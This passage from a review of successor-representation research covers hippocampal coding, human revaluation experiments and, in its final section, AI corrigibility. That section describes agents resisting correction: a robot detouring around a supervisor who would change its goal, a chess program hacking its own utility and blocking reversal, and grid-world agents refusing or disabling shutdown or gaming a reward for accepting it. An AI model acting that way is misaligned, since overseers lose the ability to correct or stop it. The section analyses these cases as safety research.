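A minority of cells did respond to the barriers. When a barrier went away and later came back, these cells tended to return to their earlier firing. Widloski and Foster interpret this as a code for local features. They suggest that the connections between the stable cells may store the layout and that replay may retrieve it. That would be closer to a one-step model used for planning than to a table of long-run visits. An SR that changed very slowly would also leave most fields stable, because it would average over the dozens of arrangements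 each rat had experienced, but that average couldn't guide a rat around the current barriers.

Other studies have found larger changes. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* (2025) reports that a new detour caused strong remapping, in which place cells changed where they fired. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) found new place fields at a recently locked door in a four-room maze, but only after replay had occurred there. The paper proposes that the hippocampus builds maps by combining reusable elements, such as the location of a wall or a goal, and uses replay to add them where they belong. The timing of the new fields is hard to explain if a cell's field changes only as the animal walks through it.

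*A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* explains the rerouted replays with Piray and Daw's default representation. It uses this instead of the SR because of the SR's problems with new policies and changed dynamics, described earlier. The simulated replays never crossed a barrier, but the model was given the barriers' positions each time they changed, so it doesn't explain how the rats learned them.

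### Grid patterns as eigenvectors

The theory links grid cells to the eigenvectors of M, the patterns over places that multiplying by M only rescales. As with the spectral features described earlier, M shares its eigenvectors with the matrix of one-step transitions. In open space these patterns are waves. Take a wave cos(kx) and an animal that moves a distance d to the left or right with equal probability. The average of the wave over its two possible next positions is

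½ cos(k(x + d)) + ½ cos(k(x − d)) = cos(kd) cos(kx),

which is the same wave multiplied by a constant.

If an animal on an open floor is equally likely to move in any direction, the successor matrix multiplies all waves with the same spacing by the same constant, whatever their direction. Any sum of these waves is therefore also an eigenvector. Adding three waves oriented 60 degrees apart produces peaks in a hexagonal lattice, and modellers often simulate grid cells this way. If grid cells encoded such eigenvectors, they would compactly summarize the successor matrix, since a few broad patterns capture most of its long-range structure.

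But two waves at right angles give a square lattice, which is also an eigenvector, so the theory needs a further reason for hexagons. It also needs a reason for the spacing of grid cells. Open space has eigenvectors at every spacing, whereas Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki give the smallest spacing in rats as 28 centimetres, with each larger one increasing by a factor of about 1.42. Keck and colleagues also note that the theory usually assumes reversible movement, with each transition as frequent as its opposite, which isn't true of a rat on a one-way route. The resemblance between grid cells and eigenvectors is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the brain computes M.

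### How neurons could learn the map

TD learning of the SR requires a separate prediction error for every possible future place. George and colleagues note that researchers have found signals resembling TD errors in the striatum, a region involved in reward learning, but say it is unclear how the hippocampus could compute them. They asked whether a known form of learning could produce nearly the same result.

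Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. This lets it record sequences, but only when the two spikes occur within about 20 to 50 milliseconds of each other. A rat takes far longer than that to walk from one place field to the next.

Theta phase precession can make place cells fire in sequence quickly enough for spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Activity in the hippocampus rises and falls 8 to 10 times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. As a rat crosses a cell's place field, the cell fires earlier in each successive theta cycle. Within one cycle, the cells for places the rat is leaving therefore fire first, and those for places ahead fire last. The population runs through a short stretch of the route in the right order about every tenth of a second.

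George and colleagues simulated an agent running around a 5-metre loop for 30 minutes, with 50 CA3 place cells connected to cells in CA1. They compared the connections that STDP produced with the successor matrix that TD learning produced from the same run. The STDP connections accounted for 87% of the variation in the TD matrix, but only 63% when the simulation left out phase precession. Without precession, the connections also lost their directional bias and took 11.5 minutes instead of 2.5 to account for half the variation.

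The figure was 88% when the agent ran back and forth, and 74% in two connected rooms. Some of the learned connections changed from excitatory to inhibitory, which individual neurons can't do. George and colleagues suggest that additional inhibitory cells could solve this problem.

*Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (Bono, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) describes a second model, which does not use the theta rhythm. In this model, a CA3 cell fires for as long as the animal stays in one section of a track, and the next cell starts firing when the animal enters the next section. Both cells drive the same CA1 cells, so the connection from the earlier section changes according to the strength of the connection from the later one, as in TD learning. Over many runs, connections form between places that are seconds apart, although the plasticity rule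 covers only milliseconds.

This network provably carries out TD(λ), a family of learning methods where λ sets how much the agent relies on later predictions and how much on the visits that actually follow. When the animal moves slowly, λ is near 0 and the network learns mostly from its own predictions. During fast replay, λ is near 1 and it learns from whole sequences. In simulations, combining slow movement with replay made early learning faster and the final error smaller. The model also predicts that if an animal spends twice as long in one section, the discount there will change, and so will the fields of the cells for that section and the next. Testing this could distinguish the model from others.

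The weaker skew in CA3 may come from a different learning rule. Some connections between CA3 cells strengthen whenever two cells fire close together in time, in either order. Keck and colleagues proved that under suitable conditions such a rule still learns an SR, but for the transitions

½(P_forward + P_backward),

where P_forward contains the probabilities of the next state and P_backward those of the previous one. For a rat that always runs the same way round a loop, the first matrix always moves one step ahead and the second always moves one step back. Their average is a random walk, so the field has the symmetrical shape in the second row of the table above.

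Simulations of repeated runs along a track used a symmetrical learning rule in CA3 and an ordinary one in CA1. Place fields shifted less in CA3 than in CA1, much as in calcium-imaging recordings published in 2021. With the ordinary rule in both regions, the difference almost disappeared. A fixed rule can't be the whole explanation, though, because CA3 fields also shift in unfamiliar surroundings.

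A map learned this way gives wrong predictions about direction, but it may be more useful when the goal moves. Keck and colleagues trained agents to reach one target, then moved the target and let them relearn only the rewards. The agent with symmetrical predictions found the new target in fewer steps on average. Its predictions depended less on the old route, so they kept more information about the layout. Dayan's 1990 agent lost this information as its behaviour improved. The ordinary learning rule did better in an environment with one-way connections.

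### Longer predictions in the subiculum

Cells in the subiculum have more varied firing fields than place cells. Some fire along a wall, and others in several corners of a room. The standard explanation for the first kind is that they are boundary vector cells, which respond to a wall at a particular distance and direction. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether both kinds could instead be successor features built on place cells.

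One study used simulated place fields as the base features φ and trained successor features by TD learning along paths that real rats and mice had taken. These animals keep close to walls. In one recording, an animal in a metre-wide box spent 86% of its time in the outer half of the floor area. An animal beside a wall will probably soon be farther along it, so the successor features stretch along the wall. Animals also pause in corners and then run quickly to the next one. Being in one corner therefore predicts being in another, and some successor features have a peak in each.

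In the recordings, 41.1% of 1,285 subicular cells met the criterion for boundary cells, compared with 35.6% of the successor features. The figure for plain place fields was lower, although the paper reports it inconsistently as both 13.9% and 287 out of 1,200. All the simulated boundary vector cells met the criterion, but this is weak evidence against that model, which describes one type of cell and not the whole population. The cells' preferred distances and directions are more informative. Both the recorded cells and the successor features mostly preferred short distances and directions at right angles to the walls, whereas the usual boundary vector model spreads its cells evenly over all directions. A modeller could choose a less even spread, but would then need to explain it.

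In a square box, corner cells made up 7% of the recorded cells, 5% of the successor features and none of the place fields.

Bennett and colleagues also compared whole populations. They divided each firing map into nine squares, measured how strongly every pair of squares correlated, and averaged the results over cells. They then correlated this pattern with the corresponding pattern from each model. The subicular data came from nine rats and five mice, and the CA1 data from eight rats.

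| Model | Fit to subiculum | Fit to CA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor features, real paths | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Successor features, random paths | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Place fields alone | 0.79 | 0.81 |

In the subiculum, the successor features trained on real paths fit significantly better than either alternative. In CA1, where the predictive map hypothesis has received most attention, the differences were not significant. This comparison did not include the boundary vector model.

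The SR also predicts that fields shift against the direction in which the animal usually runs. In 147 subicular cells with fields beside a wall, the fields tended to shift opposite to the change in running direction between sessions, with a correlation of −0.22. The correlation in CA1 was −0.11 and not significant. The effect in the subiculum is small, and the two correlations are too close to show that the regions differ.

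The regions did differ clearly in how far ahead they seemed to predict. The best-fitting γ was about 0.995 in the subiculum and 0.9 in CA1. The models took 10 to 12 steps per second, so these values correspond to horizons of roughly 20 seconds and 1 second. A prediction that reaches only one second ahead looks much like a plain place field, which would explain why the models were hard to tell apart in CA1. The short horizon may also help explain why locking a door had so little effect there, since a foraging rat is rarely within a second of going through one. If so, locked doors should change fields in the subiculum, which Duvelle and colleagues did not record.

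A two-stage version of the model, which predicted first with γ = 0.9 and then with γ = 0.995, is closer to the anatomy. However, it produced 72% boundary cells and 18% corner cells, well above the recorded proportions. The simpler model fits those proportions better, but the anatomy doesn't explain why.

### Predicting a sequence of dots

Brain imaging can test for successor-like activity in people without a navigation task. In *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex*, Ekman, Kusch and de Lange (2023) showed 35 people a sequence of four dots, A, B, C and D, that flashed in different parts of a screen in under half a second. Each person saw the same sequence hundreds of times. On some later trials, only one of the dots appeared.

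The primary visual cortex, V1, has a separate patch for each part of the visual field, so the researchers could see which missing dots the brain responded to. When B appeared alone, activity was higher at the locations of C and D than at the location of A. The SR predicts this asymmetry because B leads to C and D but not back to A. An alternative model, in which any part of the sequence reactivates all the others equally, fit the data less well, though the difference was modest (p = 0.028).

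The fitted discount factor was only 0.14. An SR with that value gives the next dot a weight of 0.14 and the one after it 0.02, so the evidence is mostly for prediction one step ahead. Activity at the locations of earlier dots also fell below the baseline, whereas the SR predicts only that it should not rise.

The hippocampus has no such detailed map of the visual field, so Ekman and colleagues trained a program to recognize the eight possible dot locations from its overall activity. The program was right 15% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Despite this weak signal, they found a significant bias towards upcoming dots. At the end of the session, they showed single dots again to map the responses. Hippocampal activity then spread to dots that were close in the sequence, whether earlier or later. This symmetrical pattern fitted the data better than the SR did.

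They also acknowledge that their design can't distinguish a stored SR from predictions that the brain computes from a one-step model when a dot appears. They consider the SR more likely because people had no decision to make on the single-dot trials, and because an earlier experiment found similar activity when people were attending to something else.

### Separating a successor code from other codes

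On a familiar route, the SR is hard to distinguish from a simpler code based on past paths. In this code, each cell comes to fire wherever the animal tended to be shortly before it reached the cell's preferred place, and fires less the longer the delay. If the firing falls off exponentially with the delay, the code is identical to the SR for any route the animal has often completed.

The two differ when a rat has experienced parts of a route only separately. Suppose it has walked from A to B many times, and at other times from B to C, but has never made the whole journey. Under the blur, the cell that prefers C does not fire at A, because the rat was never at A shortly before reaching C. Under the SR, the prediction at A includes the prediction at B, so the cell should fire at A with strength γ². With TD learning, this happens once the rat has walked from A to B again after learning that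 B leads to C.

An agent with a one-step model would also predict C from A, so joining the two routes isn't enough to identify an SR. The second test is whether the code is slow to correct distant predictions. If the rat discovers at B that the way to C is blocked, a stored SR should keep predicting C from A for a while, as in the earlier blocked-corridor example, but a one-step model should not.

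In *The Hippocampus Rapidly Integrates Sequence Representations During Novel Multistep Predictions*, Tarder-Stoll, Baldassano and Aly (2025) had 32 people learn sequences of virtual rooms, then watch videos of two new transitions that linked a pair of sequences into one loop. In a scanner, the participants saw one room and judged which of two others would come sooner.

In the first run after the change, participants were right 79% of the time on the linked sequence, and they were above chance even when the answer required crossing a new link. Hippocampal activity was already more similar between the two linked sequences in the early runs than between sequences that had stayed separate. Participants with a larger increase in this similarity tended to lose less accuracy on the linked sequence.

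TD learning from two short videos would change the predictions for the rooms next to the links and leave most others unchanged. The quick adjustment therefore favours a one-step model, or an SR that replay updates between trials. The imaging results can't distinguish between these because participants were actively working out what came next during the period analysed, so the increased similarity may reflect this planning rather than a change in stored predictions. Tarder-Stoll and colleagues also could not tell whether the increase extended to rooms far from the links.

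### Is reward kept apart?

The part of the hypothesis that matters most for changing goals is that the map contains no reward. Otherwise, a new goal would require a new map as well as new weights. Place cells are clearly sensitive to reward in some way. Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki cite recordings in which place fields cluster around rewards and objects. They reproduced this clustering with a model that learns its place cells from several inputs, including cells that fire just before or after a reward, and then learns successor features from those place cells. The model still learns reward weights separately, but moving the reward would also change the place cells and therefore the successor features.

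In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (Ormond, Serka and Johansen, 2023), rats learned to reach food in a maze while avoiding arms where something unpleasant happened. Some CA1 cells changed their place fields during learning and others kept them. The rats also learned to take different routes. Under the SR, new routes change the predictions even if reward has no direct influence on the map, so the changed fields don't show that these cells encode reward.

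The stable place fields that Widloski and Foster recorded are just as ambiguous. Before each session they moved both the barriers and the main food location, and most of the spatial code stayed the same. A predictive map that leaves out reward would be this stable, but so would cells that only signal position. Replay did reflect the new goal. It often ended at the new food location and anticipated where the rat would go.

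The visual-sequence experiment comes closer to showing prediction without reward, since people formed expectations about dots that had no value to them. But it never gave the dots a value afterwards, so it can't show whether the brain would combine those expectations with new rewards. None of these recordings includes a stricter test, which would change the reward while keeping the animal on the same routes, for example by guiding it. In such a test, the predictive code should stay the same while a separate reward signal changes, and the two together should predict the animal's first free choice.

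## How people and animals adjust when rewards or routes change

The successor representation (SR) predicts which mistakes people and animals will make after a reward or route changes, and experimenters can test these predictions from behaviour alone. They teach a participant a route to a reward, then change something near the end of it. They let the participant discover the change by starting partway along the route, then return them to the beginning and record their first choice. The participant has not travelled the whole route since the change, so this choice depends on what they have stored and any calculation they do with it.

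### Three kinds of change

In reward revaluation, the rewards at the ends of familiar routes change, but the best later choices on each route stay the same. In transition revaluation, the rewards stay where they are, but a step partway along a route leads somewhere new. In policy revaluation, the rewards change and the participant must change a later choice to benefit, as in the earlier example of the agent that collected 4 instead of 10. The best first step changes in all three tests.

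| Agent | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Model-based | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |
| SR learned by TD | Adjusts | Fails | Fails |
| SR recomputed from a one-step model before each choice | Adjusts | Adjusts | Fails |
| SR with enough replay | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |

When a simulated agent failed one of these tests, Russek and colleagues found no change to its settings, such as a different learning rate, that let it pass.

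Most of the older evidence that animals plan comes from tests that change the reward. In reward devaluation, for example, an experimenter makes a food less desirable and checks whether a rat stops working for it. A rat that stops cannot be purely model-free, but it could be using either a one-step model or a successor representation.

Russek and colleagues favour the SR partly because it fits the anatomy. Rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum no longer adjust after devaluation, while rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum still adjust, even after long training. Both regions receive dopamine, which many neuroscientists think carries the TD error for reward. Russek and colleagues propose that both regions learn values by TD, the dorsomedial from an SR and the dorsolateral from a signal of the current state alone. This would explain why dopamine seems to affect flexible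 choices as well as habits.

### Two sequences of pictures

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues published two experiments that compared these kinds of change in people. In the first, 58 people played 20 games each. In every game they watched two sequences of three pictures. One sequence, 1→3→5, ended in a reward of $1, and the other, 2→4→6, ended in $10. The participants did not choose any of the steps. They then rated which starting picture, 1 or 2, led to more money.

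In the second phase, the sequences began at pictures 3 and 4. In the reward games, the two rewards changed places, so picture 5 brought $10 and picture 6 $1. In the transition games, picture 3 now led to 6 and picture 4 led to 5, while each final picture kept its reward. Both changes made picture 1 the better starting picture. Nothing changed in the control games. Participants regularly reported which middle picture they preferred, which showed whether they had learned the change. In the third phase, they rated the two starting pictures again.

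An SR learned in the first phase predicts picture 5 from picture 1 with weight γ². If the rewards then swap places, the value of picture 1 becomes 10γ² and the value of picture 2 becomes γ², so an agent with this SR switches its preference from picture 2 to picture 1. If the transitions change instead, the agent learns that picture 3 leads to picture 6, but its SR row for picture 1 still predicts picture 5, so it still prefers picture 2.

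The researchers measured how far each person's preference moved towards the newly better start, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) reports averages of 0.52 after reward changes and 0.45 after transition changes, a modest but statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). People also took longer to answer after transition changes. In the control games, the average did not differ significantly from zero, so forgetting or careless answers cannot explain the scores in the other games.

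None of the simple agents fits these results. A model-free agent would score zero in both conditions, and a model-based agent would score equally well in both. Mixing the two would lower both scores by the same amount. A pure SR agent would score zero after transition changes, but people scored well above zero. Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed a mixture of the SR and model-based planning, in which both components respond to new rewards but only planning responds to new transitions.

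Planning seems to have caused most of the change in preferences. If it moved preferences equally in both conditions, it would account for 0.45 of the 0.52 score after reward changes, and the SR would account for the remaining 0.07, or about 13%.

### The castle task

The gap might also arise because people learn new rewards more easily than new transitions. A planner that had only partly learned the new transitions would produce the same scores. The second experiment addressed this possibility by adding policy revaluation, in which only rewards change but an SR agent should still fail.

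Participants moved through a virtual castle. From the first room they chose one of two middle rooms, and from there they chose among final rooms that contained rewards. Each person played four games, one for each kind of change and one control. In the second phase they started from the middle rooms for nine trials and experienced the change at least three times. They then made one choice from the first room. The researchers excluded anyone who had not reliably learned the best choices in the first phase.

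People adjusted less well to transition and policy changes than to reward changes. The difference between the reward and policy conditions can't be explained by rewards being easier to learn, because participants had to learn new rewards in both. This makes the second experiment stronger evidence for the SR than the first, although each person made only one test choice per condition.

### Planning during the choice or replay before it

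The mixture could arise in two ways. People might consult a stored SR and also plan with a one-step model when they choose. Or they might replay remembered steps between phases, which would correct the SR before they need it. The simulated agent described earlier, which Russek and colleagues call SR-Dyna, uses replay this way. It is named after Dyna, an older method that replays experience to update stored values.

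In the picture task, replaying a single step could be enough to adjust to changed transitions. After the change, the row for picture 3 predicts picture 6. If a person then replays the old step from picture 1 to picture 3, the row for picture 1 begins to predict picture 6 too. If people replay the right step in only some games, their average score after transition changes will be above zero but below their score after reward changes.

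Replay has a drawback for an agent whose goals change often. The updated predictions describe the best policy for the current goal, so when the goal changes again, they may be as outdated as the ones they replaced.

Russek and colleagues suggest preventing replay, for example by shortening rest periods or giving people a distracting task. An SR-Dyna agent should then still adjust to reward revaluation but fail the other two tests. A Dyna agent that replays experience only to update action values should fail all three. In the existing data, people answered more slowly after transition changes, which suggests that they did at least some planning during the choice, for which they had up to 20 seconds. If replay had finished the update beforehand, they would only have had to look up the answer, and the kind of change should have made little difference to their speed.

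### An explanation from memory retrieval

Giallanza and colleagues reproduced the gap between how people adjust to reward changes and to transition changes, using a neural network that has no table of future visits. The network stores each picture it sees as a separate memory, along with the reward and the context, which is a blend of recent pictures in which the newest count most. To estimate the value of a starting picture, the network retrieves memories that match the picture and the current context, adds the retrieved reward to its estimate, updates the context and repeats. It therefore steps through a likely future much as a planner does.

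The network never deletes old memories and sometimes retrieves an outdated one, so its preferences, like people's, do not reverse completely. It makes more of these errors after transition changes than after reward changes. When it simulates moving from picture 1 to picture 3, its context contains traces of both. The old memory of picture 5 also has both traces in its context, but the new memory of picture 6 has only the trace of picture 3, because the second phase never showed picture 1. The network is therefore more likely to retrieve the outdated memory. After reward changes, picture 5 is still the correct next picture, so the same bias helps.

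In 58 simulated runs, the network scored 0.52 after reward changes, matching the human score, and 0.34 after transition changes, where people scored 0.45. The simulations left out policy revaluation, the condition that best separates the SR from competing models. The network also partly resembles an SR, because its contexts link pictures several steps apart. Giallanza and colleagues describe it as combining key features of planning and the SR.

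The network's interference from old memories can be useful in other situations. An animal that learns an association, and then learns that it no longer holds, readapts quickly if the association returns. An agent that had overwritten the old transitions would have to learn them again.

### The same tests in a bar and an apartment

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the castle task online with 520 people who drank alcohol (*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*). Half had risky drinking habits according to a standard questionnaire. Half of each group looked for glasses of their favourite drink in a virtual bar, and the other half looked for cash in a virtual apartment. Each environment had ten states and four possible paths. Participants first completed 24 learning trials. In the next nine trials, they started from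 a later state and experienced a change. They then made five test choices from the original start without feedback.

Among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment task, the gap between reward and transition revaluation was much larger than in the 2017 study. They adjusted well to new rewards, but after transition changes they switched paths no more often than in the control condition. This pattern fits a pure SR better than the earlier mixture does. But they adjusted about as well to policy changes as to reward changes, which an ordinary SR agent should not do. They had tried the initially worst path in only about 1% of the relevant learning trials, so frequent practice on that path cannot explain the result.

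One possible explanation is a planner that learns rewards faster than transitions, which the castle task was meant to exclude. Musial and colleagues prefer a different explanation, an SR based on random choices. The first four learning trials forced everyone to take each path once, so people could have learned a map in which all paths were equally likely. A new reward anywhere on that map raises the value of the first steps that can lead to it. The map would still give wrong predictions after a transition changed.

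People would have to keep this map even after they had settled on one path. The simplest TD method also couldn't learn the map from only one trip along each path. Musial and colleagues suggest that people might first learn a one-step model and convert it into an SR, or use an eligibility trace to update the predictions for a whole path at once.

Across all 520 participants, the best-fitting model combined model-free values with a random-choice SR that kept only the columns for important destinations. Its average score was 125.8 on a measure that penalizes complexity, where lower is better. The combination of model-free values and the planner with two learning rates fitted slightly worse, with an average of 130.9. The researchers devised the random-choice models after seeing the results, so the better fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

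Response times also support the SR explanation. The low-risk drinkers in the apartment task took 529 milliseconds on average after transition changes, 576 after reward changes and 596 after policy changes. In the 2017 study, people were slower after transition changes than after reward changes. If replanning takes longer, the faster answers in the 2026 study suggest that these participants relied on their old predictions and did not notice a problem. Musial and colleagues propose testing this more directly by giving people more experience of the changed transitions. A planner that learns slowly would gradually improve, but an agent with an SR would improve only if it travelled the whole route again.

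The study tested whether heavy drinkers rely more on an SR, because an SR can produce habit-like errors that standard tests miss. The high-risk drinkers showed no sign of greater reliance. In both groups, however, the setting made a difference. The odds of switching to the new best path were 73 times higher after reward changes than after transition changes in the apartment, but only about nine times higher in the bar. In the fitted models, this difference came from a greater influence of model-free values in the bar. People learned the initial task equally well in both settings, so poor attention is an unlikely cause. But the rewards were drinks in one setting and money in the other, which may have contributed.

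### What animals learn before they find a reward

If a few forced choices can shape the map that people use later, an animal's exploration before it finds any reward should also matter, and experiments on latent learning suggest that it does. In T-maze studies by Blodgett and Tolman, some rats explored for several days without food and made no apparent progress towards the goal box. When food appeared there, between 3 and 11 days into the experiment, they had a clear advantage over rats that had found food there from the start.

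Latent learning is a form of reward revaluation in which a place that had no reward gains one, so an SR agent can do it by learning new weights.

How much an animal benefits from exploring depends on how it explores. In an experiment by Karn and Munn, described by Menezes and colleagues, one group of rats explored a maze in trials that ended at the future food location. Another group explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. When food appeared, the first group learned fastest, followed by the second group and then by rats that had not explored.

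Sutherland and Linggard found something similar with rats that had to swim to a hidden platform. Rats that already knew the platform's location did best. Rats that had experienced a platform in the wrong place were slower at first than rats new to the pool, but became faster than them after finding the correct location.

An SR would favour the future goal because exploration had ended there, since an SR depends on the policy, whereas an ordinary one-step model would not. If every exploratory trial ends at one place, the agent learns to expect to end up there, even from distant states. When a reward appears in that place, those predictions directly give values that lead the agent to it. If the reward appears elsewhere, the predictions initially lead the agent the wrong way, though much of what it has learned about the layout is still useful.

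Menezes and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing three groups of simulated agents. In the group described earlier, unrewarded trials ended at the future goal. In the second, agents started from various places and wandered until time ran out. In the third, trials ended at the wrong place. All three groups later learned faster overall than agents that had not explored beforehand, and the agents whose trials had ended at the future goal learned fastest. Their successor features already resembled those of a fully trained agent, especially near the goal. When the agents saw images of the maze, those that had explored towards the wrong place did worst in the first few rewarded trials, much like the rats in the pool.

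When trials ended at a fixed place, the researchers also made the agents replay staying there, to imitate the time that rats spend confined in a goal box. The wandering agents did not get this extra replay, so some of the advantage of ending trials at the goal may come from time spent there rather than from the paths the agents took. The same could be true of some of the rats.

Menezes and colleagues also tested Dyna-DQN, which replays experience to train a network that estimates action values. It learned about equally well whichever way it had explored, which supports their view that the differences arise because the SR depends on policy. But Dyna-DQN does not search through a one-step model when it chooses an action, so the comparison does not show how a planner would behave.

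SR agents that explored the maze with one-way doors could not turn back, so they learned to predict places further along the maze. When the researchers later removed the doors and allowed only 500 steps per trial, these agents mastered the maze, while SR agents that had explored without doors failed. Dyna-DQN gained nothing from exploring with the doors. Daub had studied rats with doors only during the rewarded phase, when rats that had never explored the maze did about as well as rats that had.

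### Old choices for new prices

An agent can store several policies and use generalized policy improvement (GPI) to compare them under a new goal, which makes it less dependent on any one policy. In 2021, Momchil Tomov and colleagues tested whether people do this. In their two-step decision task, rewards depended on several features and changed from task to task. People reused policies they had already learned when they faced new tasks, according to the summary of the study in *Multitask learning over shared subspaces*.

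In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 38 people during a similar test. On each trial, participants saw the selling prices of three kinds of gem and chose one of four cities, each with a fixed number of each kind. The prices were the reward weights and the gem numbers were the features. If a city has 120, 50 and 110 gems and the prices are 2, −1 and −1 dollars, the profit is 240 − 50 − 110 = 80 dollars.

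Each of the six blocks began with 32 training trials, in which people saw the result of every choice. These trials used four sets of prices, and the best choice was always one of the same two cities, called 1 and 4 here. More training trials followed, mixed with test trials that gave no feedback and used new prices, which made city 2 or city 3 the best choice. A planner that knew all the gem numbers should switch to those cities, while an agent that applied GPI to its two successful policies should choose the better of cities 1 and 4.

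| New prices of the three gems | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 | City 4 | GPI choice | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −1 | 80 | −90 | 90 | −100 | City 1 | City 3 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 40 | 180 | 50 | 160 | City 4 | City 2 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 180 | 200 | 30 | −120 | City 1 | City 2 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 60 | −20 | 250 | 240 | City 4 | City 3 |

People chose one of the two old cities on 68.8% of test trials, compared with 50% for random choices. When they did, they chose the better of the two 92.9% of the time, so they weren't just repeating a habit. They earned an average of 147 dollars per test trial, compared with 77 for random choices. Based on the figures in the table, perfect GPI would earn 165 dollars and the best choices would earn 180. Reusing the better old policy would therefore earn only 15 dollars less per trial than the best choices, which may have given people little reason to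 consider the other cities.

People may also have known too little about those cities, since they had visited each on only about 6% of training trials. When Hall-McMaster and colleagues later asked participants to estimate the gem numbers, those who made larger errors about cities 2 and 3 tended to reuse the old cities more often.

The prices allow another explanation. In every training task, one of the three gems was worth nothing, so people had little reason to learn how many each city had. Someone who ignored that gem in the test would choose city 1, city 4, city 1 and city 3 for the four sets of prices. The first three choices match GPI and the last is the best choice. People chose similarly, favouring the GPI choice for the first three sets of prices but splitting evenly between cities 3 and 4 for the last. However, the same structure recurred in all six blocks, so people could have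 noticed after the first block that the worthless gem would matter later.

Half of the participants fully matched the predictions of GPI, and the other half matched them only partly. Hall-McMaster and colleagues offer a different explanation for this split. Some people may have made similar choices when prices were similar, as a network that takes the goal as an input might. The last set of prices was the least similar to those in training.

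The task also tests only part of the theory, because people did not have to predict a long series of events. Each policy was a single choice of city, so its successor features were just the gem numbers in that city.

The researchers trained a program on brain scans taken during feedback to recognize the activity pattern associated with each city, then applied it to scans from the test trials, where chance was 25%. The average evidence for the better old city was 28.1% in the occipitotemporal cortex, which processes visual information, and 25.9% in part of the prefrontal cortex. This evidence was stronger than the evidence for the city that would have earned the most. In the visual region, the signal appeared before the choice screen could have caused it, and it was stronger in people who reused the old policy more often. The prefrontal signal was no longer significant when the researchers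 excluded evidence for the city a person chose, so it may reflect the decision.

To use GPI, the brain would also have to represent each policy's features, the gem numbers, so that it could multiply them by the new prices. The researchers trained a second program to recognize these numbers, but could not detect them for either old city in any of the four brain regions they examined. The scans therefore support the idea that people consider old policies, but not that they compare them as GPI does.

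## Whether separate reward weights make an agent's goals replaceable

Successor features (SFs) give a designer a convenient place to correct an artificial agent's goal, since the goal is a short list of reward weights, w. But the agent may have reasons to avoid the correction, whereas people in the gem experiment went along with it when the researchers changed the prices. The new weights may also be wrong.

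Few of the works relevant to these problems mention successor features. Most prove results about agents in general, so applying them to an agent with separate reward weights requires inference.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses agents that can change their own goals. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function plays the role of a reward function here. How the agent uses this ability depends on which utility function it scores the future with and whether it foresees that a new goal will change its behaviour.

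Suppose an office robot has one feature for cups of coffee served and one for letters delivered, with reward weights of (1, 0), so only coffee earns reward. The short route to the kitchen passes a supervisor who will change the weights to (0, 1). On that route, the robot would serve 10 cups if its weights stayed the same, but after the change it will deliver 10 letters instead. A detour avoids the supervisor but leaves time for only 8 cups.

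| Type of agent | What it expects on the short route | Weights it uses to score that | Score of short route | Score of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 10 cups | Old | 10 | 8 |
| Realistic | 10 letters | Old | 0 | 8 |
| Hedonistic | 10 letters | New | 10 | 8 |

The ignorant robot walks past the supervisor because it doesn't foresee the effect of the change. The hedonistic robot foresees it but walks past anyway, because it will be satisfied with letters by then. The realistic robot takes the detour.

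Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each type. For a hedonistic agent, the best policy is to adopt a utility function that gives everything the highest score. Their example is a chess program that exploits a bug in its text interface to set its utility to 1 forever. After that, it only has to prevent anyone from reversing the change. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself and may do so by accident. A realistic agent continues to act optimally by its original utility function, whatever changes it makes to itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it.

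The realistic agent is the safest of the three if its original goal is right. If the goal is wrong and the designers want to change it, Everitt and colleagues say the agent will resist. Their theorem doesn't prove this remark, since it covers only changes the agent makes to itself, but the reasoning is the same.

Judging from the definitions, the type of an agent with successor features seems to depend on how it learned its predictions. If nobody edited the robot's weights during training, its stored features for the short route are (10, 0), so it takes that route and is corrected, as an ignorant agent would be. If it instead learned from trips on which the supervisor changed its weights, and recorded what it did afterwards, its stored features for the short route are (0, 10). Multiplying these by the current weights gives 0, so it takes the detour. Predictions that contain no reward can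 therefore still include the effect of a new goal on later behaviour.

More experience could therefore end the ignorant robot's cooperation. Learned predictions also contain errors, and the reassuring theorem is about perfectly rational agents. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the option to self-modify can be harmful when an agent's rationality is limited.

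### A goal that rewards accepting updates

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it does not resist correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a method for turning almost any goal into a corrigible one. Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same even if its goal were certain to survive every update sent through designated channels, so the prospect of an update gives the agent no reason to behave differently.

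Simpler remedies fail in a small grid world. An agent has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. If the agent can refuse requests, it does. If the designer forbids refusal, the agent takes a detour to press the button. If the designer rewards it for accepting, it loops back to the tile to trigger more requests.

The transformation has four parts:

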